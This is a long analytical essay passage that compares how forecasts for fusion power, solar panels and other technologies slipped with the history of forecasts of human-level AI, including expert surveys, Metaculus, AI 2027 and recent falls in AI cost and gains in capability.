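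Cost trends were predictable in a limited but useful way, because Farmer and Lafond could estimate in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. Solar module prices had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, and the two researchers estimated only a 5 percent chance that prices would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Expert opinion has sometimes been less reliable. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

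Technologies improve at very different rates. On the trends in the data, a tenfold fall in cost would take less than five years for transistors, 23 years for solar modules and more than a century for milk.

The 13 technologies left out of the study include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but it limits the study's use for forecasting a new one. A forecaster would first have to know whether the new technology will improve at all, and fusion power has no cost record from which to judge that.

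### A learning rate for fusion

With no fusion plant to study, researchers have to estimate fusion's learning rate by analogy with other technologies. *Fusion power experience rates are overestimated*, published in Nature Energy in March 2026 by Lingxi Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich, estimates a rate of 2 to 8 percent, whereas earlier studies had assumed 8 to 20 percent. Tang's team used experts' judgments of how large, complex and customized fusion plants will be, and compared these with technologies whose learning rates are known.

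Published estimates of fusion's cost depend on these assumptions. *Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026) collected cost and technical data on fusion from 56 references. The average estimate was $12,592 per kilowatt of capacity for the first magnetic fusion plant and $6,086 for the tenth. Going from one plant to ten takes about 3.3 doublings, so halving the cost by the tenth plant requires a learning rate of about 20 percent.

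With Tang's range, the tenth plant would cost roughly $9,500 to $11,800 per kilowatt. Even at 8 percent, the cost would not reach $6,086 until about the 420th plant.

Böhnlein and colleagues call the learning rates in the fusion literature infeasible, because those for fission have ranged from 2 to 15 percent and have sometimes been negative. "Infeasible" is a little strong for magnetic fusion, where the implied rate averaged 19.5 percent. The average for laser fusion was 30 percent, but no study gave a cost for the first laser plant, so Böhnlein's team used the cost of the first magnetic plant plus 30 percent. Böhnlein's team also says that Tang's team considers 8 to 20 percent feasible, but Tang's team criticizes that range.

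The 2 to 8 percent range is a judgment based on the same features, which there is still no agreed way to measure. A company that built many small, identical reactors might do better, but people have argued this about small fission reactors for years, and there is still little evidence that it works.

### Money, rivals and permission

Solar panels needed patient government support. Schmidt points out that they were once the most expensive way to generate electricity, but Germany and Spain subsidized them heavily, which gave manufacturers the experience to cut costs. Research from Jessika Trancik's laboratory at MIT, as summarized by the Environmental Defense Fund, suggests that public spending on research can keep lowering costs well after a product goes on sale.

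Fusion lacked this kind of support for much of its history but may have it now. There are more than 50 private fusion companies, and such companies raised $4.5 billion in a year, according to a Financial Times piece reposted in nuclear-news' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026). In July General Fusion became the first of them to list on a stock exchange, even though its demonstration machine had missed its 2025 date, so investors apparently tolerate some delay.

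A technology can survive without steady funding if a few people persist. The University of Pennsylvania demoted Karikó in 1995 after she repeatedly failed to win grants for her work on mRNA. Her breakthrough with Weissman came ten years later.

Competition is a harder problem for fusion. A unit of electricity is the same whatever its source, so a fusion plant can charge more only if its power is more reliable or available where other sources are not. In July 2026, Dennis Whyte and Andrew Lo of MIT proposed a measure called economic Q, which MIT Climate (2026) describes as the money a plant brings in over its lifetime divided by the money spent on it. A value above one means a net gain. Lo told MIT Sloan that fusion won't get the funding it needs unless researchers translate its engineering requirements into economic ones.

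Fusion's rivals also keep improving while it is delayed. If solar modules keep getting 10 percent cheaper every year, a fusion plant that opens twenty years late will compete with modules that cost 88 percent less. Solar power also needs land, wiring and storage for cloudy weeks, which are unlikely to get cheaper that fast, so fusion could still compete. Böhnlein and colleagues doubt that it will. They put the average cost of electricity from a tenth magnetic fusion plant at about $115 per megawatt-hour, within the range of today's fission reactors, which in their view already can't compete with renewables and batteries. They want governments to concentrate on renewables. One of them, Christian von Hirschhausen, also worked on the DIW research, so the two sources aren't independent.

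Yet solar power failed this test for decades. Coal was far cheaper, and solar survived on subsidies and sales to customers the grid didn't reach.

Solar panels had the advantage of an existing grid, which fusion plants could also use. Flying cars needed airfields, training and a new system of traffic control. Wilson and colleagues observe that boilers and engines wear out within years, whereas roads and buildings can take centuries to replace, so a product that depends on new infrastructure can spread only as fast as people build it. Cars show that this dependence can delay a technology without stopping it. British law limited them to four miles an hour on country roads until 1896, and most roads were unsuitable for them, but drivers eventually got new laws and better roads.

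### Does it matter whether scientists know the theory?

Some people propose a simpler test of whether scientists understand the theory behind a technology. On this view, human-level AI must be further away than fusion. Physicists know the laws that govern a plasma, can calculate what a reactor needs, and mostly expect a large enough tokamak to pass breakeven. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, or a way to calculate how much work remains.

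A theory can show that a goal is possible and roughly how distant it is. Lawson's calculation gave fusion researchers a target in 1955 and let them discard schemes that could never reach it.

But inventors have often made things that worked before anyone could explain why. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 what limits the work an engine can get from heat. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, when nobody knew what a virus was. Bayer had sold aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. The Wrights relied mainly on measurements from their wind tunnel, because nobody could yet calculate the lift of a wing reliably.

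A known theory also does not ensure that a technology gets built. Engineers already understood airplanes and cars when Convair gave up on combining them. In the 1940s German engineers planned a railway across Europe with rails three meters apart, about twice the usual width. The railway needed no new science, but it was never built.

Engineers can know the laws of physics without knowing what a particular machine will do, as the designers of the National Ignition Facility found when their early capsules failed to ignite. Malhotra makes a similar point about nuclear plants, since the science of fission is mature.

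The theory test therefore partly repeats the cheap-trials test, because a lack of theory is a more serious handicap for a technology that is expensive to test. A good theory saves experiments, which is vital when each one takes years and costs billions. The Wrights could manage with much less theory because they could try another wing the next day.

### Scoring the cases

The table applies the seven tests to each technology as it stood before it arrived, or as it stands now if it hasn't arrived. Every "yes" counts in favor of arrival. These are rough judgments, and a reasonable person could disagree with several.

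| Test | Powered flight | mRNA vaccines | Solar panels | Driverless taxis | Fusion power | Flying cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished versions sell | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Trials are cheap and quick | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Units are small and suit mass production | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costs fall steadily | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
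| Funding survives setbacks | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Nothing cheaper does the job | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Law and infrastructure permit use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Score, leaving out unknowns | 4.5 of 6 | 3.5 of 6 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 1.5 of 6 | 1.5 of 7 |

All four technologies that arrived score at least half, and the two that have not arrived score a quarter or less. A split this clean is not convincing, because the tests came from looking at technologies whose fate was already known.

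Chance alone would produce some traits that seem to explain which technologies arrived. If a coin flip decided whether each of these six technologies had an irrelevant trait, exactly the four that arrived would have it one time in 64. Someone who considered a hundred such traits would expect to find one or two that separated the cases perfectly, and could probably think of a mechanism for each.

The scores could also easily change with a different grader. A generous one could give fusion a "partly" for selling magnets and a "yes" for its recent funding, which would raise its score to 2.5. A strict one could give driverless taxis two "no" marks, because Waymo sold no unfinished version of its taxi and because it takes millions of miles to show that a car rarely crashes. That would lower their score to 2, below fusion's 2.5.

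Nuclear fission fits the tests less neatly. In the early 1950s it would have scored a "yes" on government funding and the existing grid, and perhaps a "partly" on an early market, for submarine reactors. It would have failed on trials, unit size and cheaper rivals, and its costs later rose instead of falling. That is 2.5 out of 7, much closer to fusion's score than to solar panels'. Yet the first commercial plant opened in 1956, and fission now supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity. The tests may be better at predicting whether a technology becomes cheap and common than whether it arrives at all. If so, fusion's low score is compatible with plants that work but remain few and expensive.

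## Did forecasts of human-level AI recede like those for fusion?

Some of the founders of AI research predicted human-level machines within a few decades, and they were wrong. Herbert Simon, who worked with Allen Newell on some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same year, I. J. Good wrote in his article describing the intelligence explosion that someone would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent" machine before the end of the century. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later denied saying it, but in 1967 he had written that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence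 within a generation.

The table gives the slip rate implied by each of these forecasts and by a more modest forecast from Alan Turing. As with the technologies that arrived, the rate is 1 − R/W, where R is the forecast wait and W is the actual wait. Human-level AI has not arrived, so for three of the forecasts the wait so far gives only a minimum slip rate.

| Forecast | Deadline | Arrival | Implied slip rate |
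|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer fools 30 percent of questioners for five minutes | about 2000 | 2024 | 0.3 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer is the best chess player | 1967 | 1997 | 0.75 |
| Simon, 1965: machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | not yet | at least 0.67 |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | not yet | at least 0.43 |
| Minsky, as Life quoted him, 1970: average human intelligence | 1978 | not yet | at least 0.86 |

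These forecasts are bad, but most are not as bad as the fusion joke. If machines become able to do any work a human can do in 2030, Simon's final slip rate will be 0.69.

Two later forecasters chose dates and kept to them. In 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ran out in 2023, but the wider range has four years left. Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will match human intelligence by 2029, and since 2005 that the singularity will come in 2045. He repeated both dates in 2024. His slip rate is therefore zero, and human-level AI, which he put thirty years away in 1999, is now three years away on his forecast. His consistency doesn't show that he is right, and many of his other predictions for 2019 were wrong.

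### What other researchers expected

Simon and Minsky were famous, but their colleagues were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence group in Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. Their answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

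That survey can be used to check Bostrom's claim that the expected date has receded by one year per year. In the surveys he cites from 2012 and 2013, the most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050. Compared with Michie's 2022, that is a slip of 28 years in about 40, a rate of 0.7. Participants in the conference on artificial general intelligence said 2040, which gives a rate of about 0.45. But measured from Simon's 1965 forecast of 1985, the date slipped 65 years to 2050 in 47 years, a rate of 1.4.

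Forecasts of human-level AI receded faster than the joke's one year per year if one compares an early optimist with later surveys, but more slowly if one compares only surveys. The second comparison is fairer, although Michie's and Bostrom's surveys defined human-level AI differently, and two surveys forty years apart can't show how forecasts changed in between.

### Ninety-five predictions

A larger collection comes from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and left the date unchanged when a forecaster described something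 a little weaker or stronger than human-level AI.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories about how people choose them.

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. They rejected the law because only 12 of these predictions (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

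The other theory is that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away, which matches the "sweet spot" that Bostrom described. The data fit this better. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). If forecasters had spread their dates evenly over the next 75 years, only about 13 percent would fall in any ten-year period. The predictions therefore do cluster, but most fell outside that range, and Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure "weak evidence".

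A cluster of predictions at twenty years implies a slip rate of 1 only if it appears decade after decade. Armstrong and Sotala counted predictions from all periods together, which can't show this. Their closest evidence is that 15 predictions that had already failed, mostly made before the 1980s, had a similar spread of waiting times to the rest. That suggests forecasters in different decades favored similar waits. But 15 is a small sample, and a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a fairly short wait or was fairly old. A 1970 prediction that AI was fifty years away, for example, would not be among the failures.

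Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which would mean that expertise is useless for predicting human-level AI. The finding came from a spreadsheet error, as Armstrong and Sotala agree. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data have no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and three others appear in both groups because they gave reasons for some predictions but not for others.

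Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence, 54 percent put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47 percent of futurists, 27 percent of other AI researchers and 13 percent of everyone else. Half of that last group put it more than 75 years away. Armstrong notes that the data for each group are very sparse. Still, the differences weaken the case that the dates are pure convention, since people who knew the field in different ways gave different answers. But the people most committed to building general AI expected it soonest, which is a reason for suspicion. They may have known more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic.

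### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

A better test is to ask the same kind of people the same question every few years. AI Impacts, the group Grace works for, has done this with researchers who published at leading AI conferences. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of three surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated this for every occupation. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

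| Milestone | Survey | Year of 50 percent chance | Slip rate since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2016 | 2061 | |
| | 2022 | 2060 | −0.2 |
| | 2023 | 2047 | −10 |
| Every occupation | 2016 | 2136 | |
| | 2022 | 2164 | 4.7 |
| | 2023 | 2116 | −38 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task barely moved for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in fifteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its slip rate over the whole period is about −1.9. At that rate, the formula for the true wait reduces the 24 years that remained in 2023 to about eight, but this estimate is unreliable because almost all of the change happened between two surveys.

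The forecast date for machines doing every occupation receded much faster than fusion's between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier by more than it had receded. In the latest of the three surveys, the dates for every task and every occupation are about 70 years apart. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, including surgeon and truck driver, and name one that would be among the last to be automated.

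Smaller differences in wording also affect the forecasts. Half the participants gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. Both methods should express the same belief, but in 2023 the first put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Switching methods between surveys could have created a bigger change than the one AI Impacts found, but it used both methods each time. Even the longer figure for 2023 was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years for 2022.

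The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two, but researchers from the added venues gave answers similar to the others', so this doesn't explain the change either. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), about 15 percent of the people it reached replied, and the most-cited researchers were somewhat less likely to take part. That could bias the forecast dates, but it would have to bias one survey much more than another to produce the drop.

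Researchers also estimated dates for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school essay. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. This could be evidence that the forecasts receded, though part of the shift probably comes from the survey's design. AI Impacts kept asking about tasks even after machines could arguably do them, and participants had to give a future date, so the date for a task AI could already do might still move later. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

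### Forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has tracked AI more continuously. Its main question asks when someone will announce the first general AI system, which must meet four conditions, including some skill at robotics. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast was 50 years away in 2020, or about 2070, but had moved to 2033 by February 2026. That is a slip rate of about −6. A copy of the question page in the Longterm Wiki gives the median on 26 February as April 2033, from about 1,800 forecasters.

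The median forecast moved unevenly. It was 2031 in early 2025 and slipped by two years over the following year, a slip rate of about 2. That year's slip was faster than in the fusion joke, where the date slips by one year every year.

Metaculus has another question about a weaker form of general AI, roughly a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the forecast date moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then in about a year to January 2026. That last shift of nearly 17 years is hard to explain as a careful reassessment of the evidence, though 2042 may have been a very poor estimate.

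Metaculus attracts people who are interested in AI, which probably makes its forecast dates earlier. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events, gave a 25 percent chance of general AI by about 2048, using the same definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters more engaged with AI, gave about a 28 percent chance by 2030. The difference is partly due to ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts and partly due to who was answering. 80,000 Hours also points out flaws in the definition, since a system could do most office work but fail for lack of robotic skill, or meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

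### Two forecasters who kept changing their minds

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published unusually detailed records of its members' views, which avoid the problem of comparing forecasts from different people. The table gives median dates for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. The figures up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and those for April 2026 apply the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that month.

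| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

From their first forecasts to April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both had slip rates between −5 and −6. Kokotajlo's earliest figures are rough because he had given only a probability for 2040 and later worked out the median it implied. In 2025 both moved their dates later, Kokotajlo by about three and a half years over the year and Lifland by the same amount in nine months.

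Several newspapers reported this in early 2026 as a retreat, and some made it look bigger than it was. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) now explains in a note that 2027 was the year its authors considered most likely when it came out in April 2025. Their medians were later, because each gave some chance to dates far in the future, and Lifland's was 2031. Comparing the most likely year from 2025 with a median from 2026 therefore overstates the delay in his forecast by four years.

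The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than Lifland and Kokotajlo had expected. Lifland's median for the automation of coding, the milestone described at the start, went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August their dates changed little, but the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. Its members had previously treated this possibility in different ways. A regulation that delayed AI by five years would not change these forecasts now, so their slip rate measures only technical delays.

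### The pace of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. In August 2026 the group estimated that actual progress was at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

A pace converts directly into a slip rate. Suppose a scenario puts an event R years after it begins, and reality moves at a fraction p of its pace. After t years, the world has covered pt years of the scenario, which leaves R − pt. Someone who expects the rest to go at the scenario's original speed will now predict that the event comes t + R − pt years after the start, which equals

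R + (1 − p)t.

Each year, this date moves 1 − p years later, so the slip rate is 1 − p, or 0.25 at a pace of 75 percent. The table applies this to the automation of coding, which the scenario placed 1.75 years after its publication.

| Pace | Slip rate | Automation of coding |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | March 2027 |
| 75% | 0.25 | August 2027 |
| 70% | 0.3 | October 2027 |
| 65% | 0.35 | December 2027 |
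| 60% | 0.4 | March 2028 |

Even the slowest of these paces gives about the same slip rate as air taxis, well below the 0.75 given by the straight line through forecasts of a demonstration fusion plant. A forecaster who noticed in 2026 that events were running at a 75 percent pace could also correct for the delay by moving the date to August 2027 and leaving it there.

The pace is rather uncertain. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first put it at about 65 percent, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent, and taking their median gave 84. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graph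 that accompanied the scenario contained an error, so the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was growing either slightly faster than predicted or at two thirds of the predicted rate, depending on which curve is used.

The authors compared reality with their most likely scenario, but both had median forecasts later than 2027. A pace below 100 percent therefore also doesn't mean that AI was arriving later than they expected overall.

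By November the estimate of 70 to 90 percent was out of date in one respect. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speedup the scenario did not reach until five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent.

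In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The whole team now considers 2027 likely. His date has moved at least a year earlier in three months, a slip rate of −4 or lower. The team also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They wrote this up in a hurry and warned that the modeling might contain errors. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Being five months ahead on one measure also doesn't rule out being behind on others, such as public awareness of AI, which they call their biggest predictive error.

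### Are shrinking forecasts evidence or fashion?

Fusion forecasts also shortened after 2010, although no tokamak had beaten the 1995 record. Forecasts can therefore shorten because a field attracts money and attention, and AI has attracted far more of both than fusion.

Some changes in AI forecasts seem to follow prevailing opinion. In the AI Futures Project's own record, Lifland attributes moving his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to spending a lot of time around people who expected earlier dates. Three years before, he had allowed for the likelihood that people drawn to AI safety are biased toward early dates. In August 2026, Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods of predicting when coding will be automated, based on programmers' productivity, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave almost the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs to all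 three, and the group conceded that it might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what it already believed.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, while the dates for particular tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Most of the particular tasks were expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. But a general change of mood after ChatGPT would have produced much the same pattern, moving the date of the vaguest and most distant milestone the most.

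A better test is whether shorter-range forecasts by the same kinds of people came true early or late. If forecasters are following fashion, their near-term predictions should miss their dates, as those of several fusion companies have. In AI, many of the predicted achievements have come early. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 AI researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027. A year later they expected it in 2025, though AI could arguably already do it.

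*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a range of forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. In August 2025, Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. That was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

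The biggest error concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar reward for each. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve such a problem in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the forecast wait of 29 years turned out to be less than two, a slip rate of about −16. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts in a different survey, from 2025, disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the problems by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81 percent chance and another quarter only 30 percent.

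In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Advances they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen months, a slip rate between 0 and 0.67.

Todd has an interest in this result, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030 and readers accused him of believing company hype. His "almost everyone" is also too strong, since a survey of forecasters predicted 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 and the actual figure was 81. But the errors he lists are large, they come from people who disagreed about AI in general, and most of them underestimated progress. Fashion alone can't explain why so many achievements came earlier than forecast, though it may explain how far people moved their dates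 for human-level AI in response.

These early successes show how fast AI is improving, but not how much work remains before it reaches human level. Fusion researchers also made extremely fast progress between 1957 and 1995 on the measure they watched most closely, but their forecast dates still slipped because that measure left out so much of the work. AI forecasters could make the same mistake if running a research project or doing a whole job depends on abilities that mathematics problems and programming tests don't capture. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but correctly expected it to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now.

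## Has AI progress since 2012 broken the pattern?

In 2012 a program called AlexNet won an annual contest to label photographs, and most histories date the current period of AI from then. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, had trained AlexNet as a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Neural networks were already decades old, and the gain came largely from more data and cheaper computing.

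That makes 2012 a reasonable starting point for applying the tests that separated solar panels from fusion. Some goals AI has reached since then once looked as hopeless as fusion.

### Goals with a reputation like fusion's

Machine translation has the most similar history. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate about 60 Russian sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, expected working translation of several languages in perhaps three to five years. By 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was arguing that good, fully automatic translation was impossible. He pointed out that to translate "the box was in the pen", a machine would have to know that boxes fit in playpens but not in writing pens. In 1966 a US government committee found no prospect of useful machine translation, and American funding collapsed.

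Fifty years later, Google moved its translation service to neural networks. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al., 2016) reports that this cut errors by about 60 percent on several major language pairs. If 2016 counts as the arrival of machine translation, Dostert's forecast had a slip rate of 0.92, meaning that for six decades the arrival date receded almost as fast as fusion's does in the joke.

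John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who chaired the 1966 committee, was just as scornful about speech recognition, and in 1969 he compared its attraction to that of turning water into gasoline. In 2016 a Microsoft team reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that its system got 5.9 percent of the words wrong in recorded phone calls, about the same as professional transcribers. That same year, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, 19 years after the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that such a win might take a hundred years or longer.

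Mathematics took a little longer. In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about how likely AI was to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. A year later two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

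Within months, AI was also solving open problems in research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with a computer-checked version (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In November the company released AI solutions to two problems in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best option within given limits. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in the field (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

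These cases make it hard to argue that decades of missed dates reveal a permanent barrier. They are weaker evidence about human-level AI, because machines reached each goal while still far from matching people's general abilities. Bar-Hillel thought translation would require broad knowledge of the world, and today's language models have a lot of it, but AlphaGo reached its goal without any.

### Users and revenue

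No AI system can yet do everything a person can, but unfinished versions sell very well. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT had 100 million in late 2023. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has also more than doubled.

Revenue has grown even faster. The combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, according to the research group Epoch AI. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's alone was about $50 billion, though Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that it had hardly moved in two months.

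OpenAI sells at a loss, with third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. But solar manufacturers still learned how to improve from subsidized sales, and AI companies learn from their customers in the same way.

### Thirteen times cheaper every year

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. On five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score over three years. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which leaves about 8 percent of the original cost after a year, a 13-fold fall.

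One of the benchmarks is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on it cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question.

At 13-fold a year, prices fall tenfold in about eleven months. On Farmer and Lafond's trends, the same drop takes nearly five years for transistors and 23 years for solar modules. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report behind the estimate, finds that electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never got cheaper this fast either.

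The rate is an average. Costs fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The early fall may be faster because the model's maker can briefly charge a premium. Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a fall of 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another, and a second study that found rates from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Even the lowest of these rates is much faster than solar's.

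Readers of the article raised two good objections. Nils Lehr pointed out that investors cover AI companies' losses, so their subsidy may explain part of the fall in price. Another reader argued that the cost of finished work includes failed attempts, checking and a person's approval, and expected that cost to fall much more slowly, though nobody seems to have measured it.

Quiggin's more dramatic outcome requires people to spend more in total as computing gets cheaper. So far they have, although better models explain part of the increase. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

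### How quick are the trials?

AI researchers can usually try an idea in hours or days. METR makes about 1,000 separate runs to test a new model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This could take a day if nothing broke, but in practice it takes a week or two. The National Ignition Facility fires one to three shots a day, so 1,000 shots would take between one and three years.

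Training a leading model takes months, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. Researchers limit the time and expense by testing ideas on small models first.

Trials also require a way to judge whether each attempt worked. Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. AI therefore meets this requirement easily for some kinds of work but barely at all for others.

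### Task time horizons

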